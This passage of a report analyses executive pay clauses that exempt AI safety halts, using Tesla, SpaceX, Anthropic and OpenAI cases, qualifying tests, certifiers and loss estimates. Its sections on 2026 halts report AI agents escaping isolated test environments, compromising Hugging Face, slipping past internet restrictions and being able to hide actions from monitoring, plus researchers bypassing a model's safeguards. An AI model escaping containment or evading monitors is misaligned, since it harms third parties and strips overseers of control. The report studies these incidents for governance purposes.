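If only the operating goals are considered, the clause may also make it better for an executive to wait for a regulator's order than to stop the fleet herself. She might find a serious defect and expect the regulator to discover it within a few months. If she stops the fleet now and misses the goal, the miss probably counts against her. If she waits and the regulator orders a stop, the clause may excuse the miss, and if the regulator never acts, the fleet keeps running and she may reach the goal.

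She also has reasons not to wait, because an accident in the meantime could injure people and destroy the market value she needs to earn her shares. She might lose little by stopping first if the regulator soon issued an order anyway, since the order could then count as a Covered Event. The incentive to wait is strongest when an early stop would fix the problem so quickly that no order followed. There is no evidence yet that the clause has influenced a decision at Tesla, and Musk cannot use it before September 2028.

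A short halt matters less under this award than the year-long halt in the example. The robotaxi goal requires an average of 1 million vehicles in operation over three months. If Tesla had 1.2 million and grounded them all for one of those months, the average would fall to 0.8 million, but Tesla could still reach the goal a few months later. Once Tesla meets a goal, a later halt doesn't undo it.

### Musk's awards at SpaceX

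Musk's two awards at SpaceX, which also develops AI, have no comparable clause. SpaceX's *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026) for the Mars award has one provision on adjusting the goals, which lets the board "equitably adjust" the market-value goals after "material corporate actions, acquisitions or dispositions". The board has no stated power to adjust the goal of establishing a colony. The agreement for the award tied to data centers in space, also titled *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026), has the same wording.

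Because "material corporate action" appears alongside acquisitions and dispositions, it more naturally refers to deals and reorganizations than to a safety halt, though its everyday meaning might include one. The agreement makes the board's interpretations binding, so a generous board could try the broader meaning, but an executive could not rely on that in advance.

Musk needs an exemption less at SpaceX than at Tesla, because neither SpaceX award has a deadline. SpaceX's market-value test is also easier to pass after a temporary fall, since it uses the company's value on a single day rather than an average over months. The board can certify the market-value and operating goals on different dates, so a market-value goal that SpaceX has met appears to still count even if a later halt lowers the share price.

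The company used its power to adjust the market-value goals after it merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. The board raised every goal in the Mars award by 25%, according to a draft prospectus from SpaceX (2026), so the first rose from $400 billion to $500 billion and the last from $6 trillion to $7.5 trillion. The increase kept Musk from earning shares just because the merger had made the company larger. The number of shares has also changed since he signed the agreement, from 200 million to the 1 billion that Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports from the public filing in May. A five-for-one share split would produce that increase.

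The draft prospectus also contains two examples of reset goals. In one, Musk had an award from xAI that depended only on valuation, and he had already earned the first of its 12 parts. In March 2026 SpaceX canceled the whole award, including the part he had earned, and replaced it with the one that also requires data centers in space, which made his shares harder to earn.

The other reset concerned chief financial officer Bret Johnsen, who had 800,000 options that depended on free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays for its operations and investments. In January 2026 the board changed the measure to adjusted EBITDA, a form of operating profit that leaves out depreciation. Johnsen now earns 74,225 options for each $10 billion of this profit in fiscal years 2025 through 2029. Heavy spending on rockets or data centers reduces free cash flow immediately but barely affects the new measure.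 The board made the change after 2025 had ended, although that year counts toward the new goal. Johnsen earned no options for 2025, but the case shows that a reset can let a board choose a measure when it already has a good idea of the results.

Neither company's agreements list a voluntary AI safety halt as a reason for relief. This is weak evidence about other boards, since both companies' awards are unusual and went to the same man. The Pearl Meyer survey counted AI goals but not exemptions, so a clause for voluntary halts may already exist at another company.

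### What shareholders would see

Shareholders can study the Tesla and SpaceX terms because both companies filed the agreements publicly. A company's annual proxy statement also explains its pay decisions, in a section called Compensation Discussion and Analysis. The US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced that section in 2006 because tables alone gave investors too little context, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026).

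The SEC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of these rules on November 13. Companies must follow the existing rules until the agency adopts a final version. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), so the details could change.

The SEC's proposal would cut the required topics in the pay discussion from seven to three, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). One of the three is the material elements of pay and how the company determines the amounts. If an exemption restored a large part of an executive's award, the company would struggle to explain the amount without mentioning the exemption. But the SEC would also delete its list of 15 example topics, leaving companies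 freer to decide how much detail to give.

New tables would show executives' pay at grant and the pay they earned. In the earlier example of a $4 billion halt, the table of earned pay would include the full $9.5 million the executive received. The summaries of the proposal mention no separate column for the $3.8 million the adjustment restored, so shareholders would have to find it in the written explanation. A board could solve this by promising in the award to publish both figures.

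The proposal would also generally limit reporting to the chief executive and the chief financial officer, whereas the rules now usually cover at least five executives. At an AI company, the head of research or security may be the person who recommends or orders a safety halt. Shareholders might never learn that such a person had an exemption or how much it was worth.

The proposal would also change the table that compares pay with performance. Rules the SEC adopted in 2022 require companies to report their total shareholder return, their peers' return, their net income and a financial measure of their own choice, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Dodd-Frank Act Pay-Versus-Performance Rules* (2022). The proposal would keep only the company's own shareholder return mandatory. An add-back cannot alter that figure, so it would remain a useful check on adjusted results. But without the peer figure,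 shareholders would find it harder to tell whether the share price fell because of a halt or an industry-wide decline.

In May 2026, the SEC made a separate proposal to relieve many listed companies of some pay rules. It would leave disclosure unchanged for large accelerated filers, the SEC's category for the biggest listed companies, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026). Companies that qualify for the relief would no longer have to hold an advisory vote on pay, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster. Even very large AI companies could qualify if they listed recently. Particle News' *SEC proposes two tier filer overhaul that would narrow full disclosure rules* (2026) describes a five-year wait before the full rules apply to newly listed companies, though it is an aggregator's summary and so only a tentative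 guide. If the SEC adopted such a period and it covered SpaceX and Anthropic, their shareholders might have no regular vote on an exemption until the next decade.

### Accounting, approval and directors' duties

An exemption can also affect the cost a company reports for an award. Companies value share awards under the US accounting standard ASC 718, and SpaceX's pay tables, for example, use fair value on the grant date. Tesla gave Musk's award a preliminary accounting value of $87.75 billion, according to Meridian, although the shares themselves were worth about $141.5 billion that day. A lower accounting value makes sense because Musk may never earn the shares and must give up their starting value if he does.

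A company can take an exemption into account when it first values an award if the board includes the exemption from the beginning. Adding one later changes an award the company has already valued, so the directors would need to ask the auditors whether the change creates an additional cost, and whether the answer depends on how much discretion the committee has. They should also ask about revenue goals and market-value goals separately, because the accounting may differ.

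Shareholders sometimes have a binding vote on an award in addition to the advisory pay vote. Under the stock exchange's rules, Tesla could not issue Musk's shares until its shareholders approved the award, including the exemption, which they did in November 2025. The agreement requires Musk and the disinterested directors to consent to later changes, but it does not require another shareholder vote. The law or the exchange might still require one, so a company would have to check before changing an important term.

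A shareholder vote is a weaker safeguard when the executive controls the result. Bloomberg Law reported that Musk held 85.1% of the voting power at SpaceX before its shares were listed. If he could use all of that power to vote on his own exemption, approval would reveal little about what other investors thought.

Directors must also be able to defend the exemption as a decision made for the company, not a favor to its executives. To reduce the risk that it looks like a favor, Tesla's agreement leaves decisions to directors who are disinterested under the Texas Business Organizations Code. It also protects them from personal liability for decisions made in good faith. A shareholder could still argue that they acted in bad faith, for instance by approving a Covered Event that they knew had not held Tesla back.

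Such a shareholder might bring a derivative lawsuit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. Meridian points out that Texas corporate law would govern any derivative suit over the grant of Tesla's award, because Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. Directors of a Delaware company would need advice on Delaware law and could not assume that Tesla's procedure would protect them. In either state, the directors would want a record of why they expected the exemption to benefit the company. That record would be more convincing if they wrote it before a halt, when they don't know which executives will need relief or how much it will be worth.

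### What becomes harder after the grant

When a board grants an award, it can choose any of the forms described above and state that the company's own safety halts are eligible. It can also name the certifier, who will decide whether a halt qualifies, and set the method for estimating the loss. Executives then know the terms before they decide whether to halt.

Adding an exemption later may be contractually easy. At Tesla, the disinterested directors and Musk would both have to agree, but Musk would have no reason to refuse a change that helped him. SpaceX can amend its agreements without his signature if the change does not harm his rights. Justifying the exemption would be harder, because the directors would know who would benefit and what he would gain. If they added it after a halt had ended, they also could not claim that it had encouraged the halt.

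Taking an exemption away is harder because both companies need Musk's consent to a change that would reduce his rights. A board that writes a vague or generous clause may have to keep it until the award ends, so it has good reason to start with a narrow exemption and widen it in later grants if it proves too strict.

A board can also limit its own power to relax pay terms later. Tesla's general share plan bans repricing, which usually means lowering the price at which executives can buy shares after the market price has fallen. The board can amend almost any part of the plan except that ban. An AI company could bar its board from adding or widening an exemption once a halt has begun. The directors would then have to decide in advance which halts deserve protection, and they could not help an executive who halted work for a good reason they had not foreseen.

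## Which halts should qualify

A board that wants to define eligible halts in advance can choose among three tests. Under the narrow test, a halt qualifies only if a government body ordered it. Under the middle test, a halt qualifies only if the company had already published the threshold for stopping and an independent certifier confirms that the system reached it. Under the broad test, any halt qualifies if the board or management ordered it in good faith for safety.

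The narrow test is the easiest to apply, since executives can hardly invent a government order. But an executive who receives one has little choice about halting, so protecting her shares barely affects her decision. The protection may help earlier, by giving her less reason to hide a danger from officials. The test wrongly excludes every halt a company chooses for itself, so, like Tesla's "outside the company's control" wording, it can make it financially safer for an executive to wait for an order than to halt voluntarily. It also wrongly admits orders that officials issue by mistake or for reasons unrelated to danger.

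The middle test covers voluntary halts but leaves out halts for unforeseen hazards, which have no threshold. It can also let ordinary delays qualify. Suppose a model reaches a published danger threshold in March, and the company releases it three months late because a data center isn't ready. A careless certifier might attribute the whole delay to safety.

The broad good-faith test covers unforeseen hazards, but it depends on what executives believed, so a sincere overreaction would qualify. False safety claims would also be hard to disprove. The test would exclude a halt that a board makes only to obey an order it thinks mistaken, because the board has not made a safety decision of its own.

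### The halts of 2026

Several halts by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 show how much the tests differ. The table is based on the assumption that both companies had an exemption in their pay terms.

| Halt | Narrow test | Middle test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 (June) | Qualifies | Fails: no published threshold | Doubtful: Anthropic opposed it |
| OpenAI delays GPT-5.6 (June to July) | Fails: a request, not an order | Fails: no known threshold | Doubtful: OpenAI protested |
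| OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-running model (disclosed in July) | Fails | Fails: existing tests missed the problem | Qualifies |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (announced in August) | Fails | Qualifies in part at most | Qualifies |
| OpenAI delays Astra (August) | Fails | Qualifies if a certifier agrees | Qualifies |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models (September) | Fails | Fails: no published threshold | Qualifies |

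Only the Fable 5 suspension clearly passes the narrow test. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department sent the order.

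The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which less capable models found the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) points out that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis.

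Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. Its management had not concluded that Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell, so this halt would not qualify for relief under the broad test, read literally, even though it is the only one that passes the narrow test. A board that adopts the broad test should therefore list government orders separately.

The order also shows why a narrow test needs careful wording. It applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic also cut off its American users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A strict compensation committee could argue that nobody had ordered that part of the halt. The clause could avoid this dispute by covering whatever the company reasonably has to do to comply.

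At about the same time, the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed under protest, and Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. A company that refuses such a request may then receive an order, so a clause that covers only orders gives executives a reason to refuse. A board could remove that reason by also covering written requests from named agencies.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the slowdown to two developments. The first was in July, when OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke out of their closed environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second was early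 evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks.

Only the evidence about Astra involved a published threshold. Under the middle test, a certifier would have to decide how much of the pause was due to Astra rather than the break-in. OpenAI later described the pause as a response to the break-in, so the share due to Astra may be small.

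The delay to Astra itself fits the middle test much better. It fails the narrow test because OpenAI told the White House about it voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Because this was the company's own conclusion, the middle test would still require an independent certifier to confirm it.

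The September pause began with another escape, on September 20, when an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls and fixed flaws that its own agents found while trying to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused because a control it relied on had failed, not because a model had reached a published capability threshold.

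The pause disclosed in July is an even clearer case of an unforeseen problem. OpenAI cut off internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways existing tests had not caught. It developed new tests only afterward, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The pause probably cost little revenue because the model was in limited internal use, but a similar discovery after release could be expensive.

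The middle test, applied strictly, would have covered the Astra delay and perhaps part of the reinforcement-learning pause. A board that wants to encourage halts like these would have to widen the test.

### Acting on early evidence

OpenAI disclosed the Astra delay on August 7 but did not announce that the model met the threshold until September 1. If an exemption began only when a company confirmed the danger, executives would face pay penalties for those 25 days, or for the whole halt if later tests cleared the system.

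In the earlier example of a $4 billion halt, the executive lost award shares worth $3.8 million. Suppose the exemption covers only confirmed dangers and the early evidence has a 30% chance of being right. If she halts immediately, she has a 70% chance of losing those shares, an expected loss of about $2.7 million. Her award is safer if she keeps the system running until the test results arrive, but the board wants her to halt it before then.

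A halt should qualify for the exemption from its first day if the evidence available at the time justified it, even if the danger later proves unreal. Whoever certifies the halt would need dated records of what executives knew when they ordered it. Protection should end soon after tests clear the system, because continuing the halt beyond that point can delay work unnecessarily.

### Where a halt begins and ends

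The exemption should cover pauses in testing and training as well as release delays, even though a release delay is easier to connect to a missed revenue goal because the product is closer to sale. Both escapes from OpenAI's controls happened during testing or training, so an exemption limited to release delays would leave out some of the most dangerous periods. It would also give executives a reason to finish building a dangerous model before they stopped. Training runs also stop for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips or disappointing results, so the company should record its safety reason at the time of the pause.

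A company can also restrict access to a model instead of withholding it. When OpenAI announced that Astra was nearly ready, for example, it planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. If an exemption covered only complete stops, executives could protect their shares by withholding the whole model but not by releasing a restricted version. They might then withhold the model even when restricting it would be just as safe and cost less.

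Counting every restriction would be worse, because the company could blame almost any lost sale on its safeguards. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some harmless requests, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Both are ordinary costs of running such models. A restriction should qualify only if it temporarily replaces a complete halt that would have qualified, and only if it closes off an identifiable product or group of customers. The temporary limits on Astra's cybersecurity functions might meet that standard, but Fable 5's original filters would not, because they were part of the product from the start.

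A minimum length would simplify the committee's work but exclude important cases. A 30-day minimum would have excluded the 19-day Fable 5 suspension, the two-week training pause and the September pause, which lasted at most 11 days. It would also give an executive a reason to extend a 25-day halt to 30 days. The board doesn't need a minimum, because the committee has nothing to restore if a short halt doesn't reduce the payout.

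The definition of "safety" should also include some security failures. The test should be whether the company stopped because of harm the AI system might do, however the problem arose. During its September tests, for example, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Closing a website for a day to fix such a flaw is ordinary security work, but the stop should count as a safety halt if the flaw could let a dangerous model escape or let thieves copy it.

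An industry-wide slowdown is harder to cover in a pay award. In August OpenAI paused alone, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 12, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea the same day. Berkowitz (2026) cautioned in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Their endorsements alone should not qualify, because they didn't stop any particular system for any particular period.

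If the companies later agreed on fixed stops, boards could take them into account when setting goals for new awards. Awards already running might need an exemption, but only for stops set by an outside body. Otherwise executives at rival companies could agree to hold back products and all keep their shares, while customers lost the benefits of competition. Some critics already distrusted the companies' motives in September, when David Sacks, a former Trump official, warned that he would regard the campaign as a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control) unless they slowed down voluntarily.

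### When the company caused the hazard

A fault exclusion, which denies relief for the company's own failures, should depend on whether the company neglected a precaution that it had promised to take or that a competent developer would have taken. Having created the hazard can't be enough by itself to deny relief, because an AI company creates the hazards in its models by building them.

OpenAI built Astra, a model with strong hacking skills, tested it, and held it back when the results were worrying. Discovering that the model could be dangerous is not, by itself, evidence of neglect, and a board that denied relief in this case would penalize executives for testing.

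The July break-in is a harder case. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. The test ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident, which suggests it had effective protection but did not use it in the test. It also acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

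Afterward, OpenAI tightened its limits on internet access and began building more isolated test environments. Companies often learn from accidents they could not reasonably have foreseen, so these improvements don't prove that the earlier precautions were negligent. A certifier would have to ask what OpenAI knew before July and what other developers were doing in similar tests.

A certifier would have more information for judging the September escape, because OpenAI had published a rule for its most serious alerts in August. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In September, the training run did not stop automatically, as it was expected to, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the rule applied to that alert, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours.

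Even a justified fault exclusion can discourage an executive from halting a dangerous system. Suppose she discovers that her team left out a promised safeguard and that the system is now dangerous. Under the exclusion, she loses the $3.8 million in shares from the earlier example if she halts, but keeps them if she continues and nobody discovers the failure. The exclusion may have encouraged her to take more care beforehand, but after the mistake it gives her a reason to hide it.

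A board can reduce this problem by restoring the shares lost to the halt and imposing a separate penalty for the failure. The penalty must be lower for executives who stop promptly and report what happened, because halting makes the failure easier to discover. If H is the penalty after a prompt halt, C is the penalty if the failure comes to light after they continue, and q is the chance that it does, executives have no reason to avoid halting as long as:

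H ≤ q × C

If C is $3.8 million and q is 40%, H can be at most $1.52 million. If q is 10%, the limit falls to $380,000. The calculation leaves out the executives' existing holdings and the damage an accident might do, but it shows that the discount for stopping promptly may have to be large when failures are easy to hide.

A very small penalty would give executives little reason to prevent mistakes. The board could therefore keep the full fault exclusion for serious cases, such as ignoring a known danger, concealing it or repeating a failure after an earlier halt. Under that rule, the August pause would probably still qualify unless executives had ignored warnings before July. The September pause would be more doubtful, because OpenAI had already promised stronger controls on internet access. The company could reply that in August it had only begun adding those controls and that the gap in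 September was new.

The board should also judge fault separately for each executive. A chief financial officer, for example, may have had no control over a failed test environment. A new chief executive who stops a system because her predecessor neglected it should not lose shares for discovering the problem.

### Whether safety frameworks can serve as triggers

AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will assess and control severe risks. A board could use these as triggers instead of writing its own thresholds, but many are vague about when a company must stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

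Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development. Some companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so a system could become acceptable because a rival had released an equally dangerous one. A certifier applying such a threshold would have to make much of the safety decision itself.

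These scores are limited evidence about pay terms because they measure what companies promised in writing, not what they did, and because they predate the 2026 changes. A framework with a poor overall score may still contain a usable threshold.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is fairly specific, so a certifier would know what to look for. A model can reach it either by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence included successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, though a certifier might reasonably ask whether those were enough to count as "many" systems.

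Reaching the threshold does not automatically require a halt. OpenAI decided it could release Astra after strengthening its safeguards, even though the model remained at the Critical level. To qualify for the pay exemption, a halt therefore needs to involve both a dangerous capability and safeguards that fall short of a stated standard. The exemption would end once the safeguards met that standard.

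Companies can change their frameworks during a three-year award. Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. According to Semafor, it dropped this pledge in February 2026 and adopted more flexible responses. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

If an award had relied on that pledge, Anthropic's change could have removed the trigger. A board can prevent this by copying the threshold into the award on the grant date and applying later changes only to new awards. However, the copied threshold may become outdated as models and tests improve. An independent certifier could approve a replacement, but only before executives begin a halt.

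Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge does not count against an exemption. A promise to halt can force a company to stop while its rivals continue. An exemption leaves the company free to keep going and protects executives' shares if it stops, so a board could reject the promise and still accept the exemption.

The award could also set a lower threshold for relief than the framework sets for required action, so that executives can stop early without losing shares. This may be easier than tightening the framework. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, so companies may prefer vague frameworks, which make violations harder to prove.

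The September pause suggests another kind of trigger. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was acceptably safe, relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. A company could publish its most important assumptions in advance and let a halt qualify if any of them proved false. Anthropic took a related position in August, citing a 186-page risk report to argue that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The same argument would support a pause if those safeguards failed.

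This trigger would have covered the September pause if OpenAI had published the assumption beforehand. It would have covered the failures that led to the July pause only if someone had thought to write down the right assumption. For hazards nobody foresaw, the board could allow relief without a published trigger but require stronger evidence and a certifier from outside the company.

### Who should certify a halt

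A certifier needs enough information to judge the danger, the authority to make a final decision, and no financial stake in that decision, but none of the obvious candidates has all three.

| Certifier | Authority | Information | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulator | May be able to order a halt, but has no clear duty to certify one for pay | Can test models, but may rely on the company for internal records | Usually none in the shares, though it may have political interests |
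| Outside evaluator | Cannot order a halt, but the award can make its decision binding | Depends on access from the company | May rely on the company for fees or access |
| Board safety committee | May have power to stop a release | Can obtain internal evidence quickly | Members may own shares or serve alongside the executives |

Shareholders would take a regulator's approval seriously, but the law often gives regulators no clear role. Perez examined 40 AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping AI systems, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation could resume. A company that asks a regulator to certify a voluntary halt might never receive an answer.

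The Fable 5 suspension shows that officials can sometimes do part of the job. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. But he also presented the work as strengthening American leadership in AI, and officials with that goal might be reluctant to endorse a long halt.

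Outside evaluators may be better placed to judge a voluntary halt. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times reported in October that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. An evaluator with that much access might be able to confirm that a halt was justified but not say when it should end. The award should therefore guarantee access until the evaluator has decided both questions.

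A board committee can act faster. OpenAI's four-member Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a system it considers unsafe, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was to sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and attend the for-profit company's board meetings as a non-member. The other three members also served on OpenAI's board. Altman left the committee in 2024, which appeared to make it more independent.

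Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. Without that record, shareholders can't tell how willing the committee is to overrule management. O'Brien describes its power over releases, so it is less clear whether the committee has authority to judge a training pause like the one in September. If the committee ordered a halt itself, it would be reviewing its own decision when it certified that halt for pay purposes.

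A certifier who owns company shares may hesitate to confirm a serious danger, because the announcement could lower the share price. Paying the certifier in cash avoids that conflict. Some people argue that safety staff should own shares, because a warning is more convincing when it costs them money. That argument applies better to the person who raises the alarm than to the certifier, who must judge the evidence without a personal stake.

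Combining a board committee with an outside evaluator would use the strengths of both. The committee could make a provisional decision within days, so executives would know early whether the halt was likely to qualify. The evaluator would then examine the records and make the final decision before any extra shares vested. The compensation committee could not override a refusal and would only calculate the payout. To stop management from seeking out a favorable evaluator, the award should name the evaluator, set its fee in advance and bar the company from replacing it while a decision is pending.

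## How to calculate the loss a halt caused

After a certifier confirms that a halt qualifies, the compensation committee must work out what the halt cost. The accounts contain the company's actual results, but the committee has to estimate what the results would have been without the halt, and every add-back depends on that estimate.

Courts calculate similar losses when they award damages. *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025), a chapter of a manual for US judges, defines a loss as the difference between the plaintiff's actual position and the position he would have been in "but for" the harmful act, minus any costs he avoided because of the act. A compensation committee can calculate the loss from a halt the same way. But in a lawsuit the other side hires an expert to challenge the estimate, and nobody at a committee meeting has that job unless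 the board assigns it.

### Lost sales and late sales

Larkfield is an invented AI company with a three-year revenue goal of $120 billion. Early in the second year, it takes its main model off sale for three months because of a safety problem, and it ends the three years with revenue of $111 billion. The halt deferred $12 billion of sales, but some customers waited, and $5 billion of those sales came back before the period ended. The halt therefore caused a net loss of revenue of $7 billion. Without it, Larkfield would have had revenue of $118 billion, still $2 billion short of its goal.

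The executives' performance share award pays 50% of the target number of shares if revenue reaches 90% of the goal, 100% at the goal and 200% at 110% of the goal. The payout rises in a straight line between those points, and the award pays nothing if revenue is below 90% of the goal.

| Revenue that the committee counts | Share of the goal | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| $111 billion, with no adjustment | 92.5% | 62.5% |
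| $118 billion, with the net loss added back | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| $123 billion, with all deferred sales added back | 102.5% | 125% |

Adding back the full $12 billion counts the recovered $5 billion twice, because those sales are already in the reported $111 billion. This mistake makes Larkfield appear to have beaten a goal it missed, and its executives earn about a third more shares than they would have without the halt.

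If the $5 billion had come back a month after the period ended, the committee would have been right to add back the full $12 billion. Reported revenue would have been only $106 billion, too little for any payout, and the adjusted result would still have been $118 billion. But the late sales would help the executives meet the goal of their next award, so the committee should subtract $5 billion when it measures revenue for that award.

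A profit goal needs a smaller add-back if the halt also saved money. Suppose Larkfield would have spent $2 billion on computing to serve the customers it lost. Its lost profit is $5 billion if it avoided that expense, but the full $7 billion if it had rented the chips on a long contract and still had to pay for them.

Allen and colleagues also list mitigation, the plaintiff's efforts to reduce his loss, among the limits on damages. If Larkfield could have sold customers an older, safer model during the halt but did not try, the committee should leave those missed sales out of the add-back.

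Delay can matter even when the customers return, because a measure such as OpenAI's "time-discounted revenue" would presumably give late sales less weight. *The Accuracy and Manipulability of Lost Profits Damages Calculations* (2006) likewise adjusts lost profits to their present value. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $5 billion that arrives a year late counts as about $4.5 billion, which raises Larkfield's net loss to about $7.5 billion.

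### Estimating sales that never happened

A real committee could not look up the $12 billion. Economists often estimate lost sales by comparing a company with itself at another time, or with a similar company that the event did not affect. The committee could also use the company's own forecast from before the halt. These methods can give quite different answers, as they do here for Larkfield:

| Basis of the estimate | Deferred sales | Net loss | Payout |
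|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the three months before the halt | $9 billion | $4 billion | 79.2% |
| Forecast from before the halt | $12 billion | $7 billion | 91.7% |
| Growth at a rival that kept selling | $15 billion | $10 billion | 108.3% |

The first estimate is too low if Larkfield was growing. The second depends on a forecast that the executives may have inflated. The third is probably too high, because some of the rival's growth came from customers who left Larkfield during the halt. The recovered $5 billion is also uncertain, since a sale after the halt could be a delayed purchase or one that the customer would have made then anyway. Orders that customers signed before the halt, and cancellations that mention it, are better evidence than any of these estimates, but they rarely cover all the sales.

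A board should therefore choose the method when it grants the award. If the committee chooses after the halt, it can set the payout anywhere from 79% to 108% and defend each figure as an honest estimate. Errors also change the payout more above the goal, where each extra $1 billion adds 8.3 percentage points, than below it, where each adds 4.2. Capping the adjusted payout at 100% would remove the larger errors, but it would also give fewer shares to executives who would have beaten the goal.

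The estimate must exclude losses that the halt did not cause. Allen and colleagues recount that in *Comcast v. Behrend*, the US Supreme Court faulted a damages model because it did not isolate the loss from the injury in dispute. A committee that blamed the halt for Larkfield's whole $9 billion shortfall would make the same mistake, since $2 billion of it came from ordinary weakness in sales.

OpenAI's shortfall in late 2026 would be much harder to divide among its causes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributed much of the stalled growth to a sluggish debut for the GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI was also competing fiercely with Anthropic, and both companies had cut some prices. The article does not mention OpenAI's safety halts. They might still have contributed, for instance by leaving less time to improve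 the model, but the fact that the shortfall followed a halt is not enough to show that they did.

The size of that shortfall is also easy to misread, because OpenAI's $50 billion measures the current pace of sales, not a year's actual revenue. Clubic's *Accueil mitigé de GPT-6.2*, a French account of the same news, explains that the figure combines income from active subscriptions with a twelve-month projection of recent use. If $50 billion was 20% below target, the target was about $62.5 billion and the gap was $12.5 billion a year, or about $3.1 billion a quarter. A committee that added the full $12.5 billion to actual revenue to correct for one quarter's shortfall would restore four times the amount lost.

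### Training pauses

The loss from a training pause is harder to calculate because the company may lose no sales until long after training resumes. The textbook chapter *Economic Framework for the Lost Profits Estimation Process* recommends establishing the cause of a loss first and then the period over which it occurred. Both are fairly clear when a company takes a product off sale, but after a training pause the committee has to work out how the pause affected sales of a later product.

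Suppose instead that Larkfield keeps its model on sale but pauses training for three months in the middle of the second year. Its next model comes out at the start of month 34 instead of month 31. The new model adds $1 billion a month to revenue, so the 36-month period includes three months of those extra sales instead of six, and the revenue counted toward the award falls by $3 billion.

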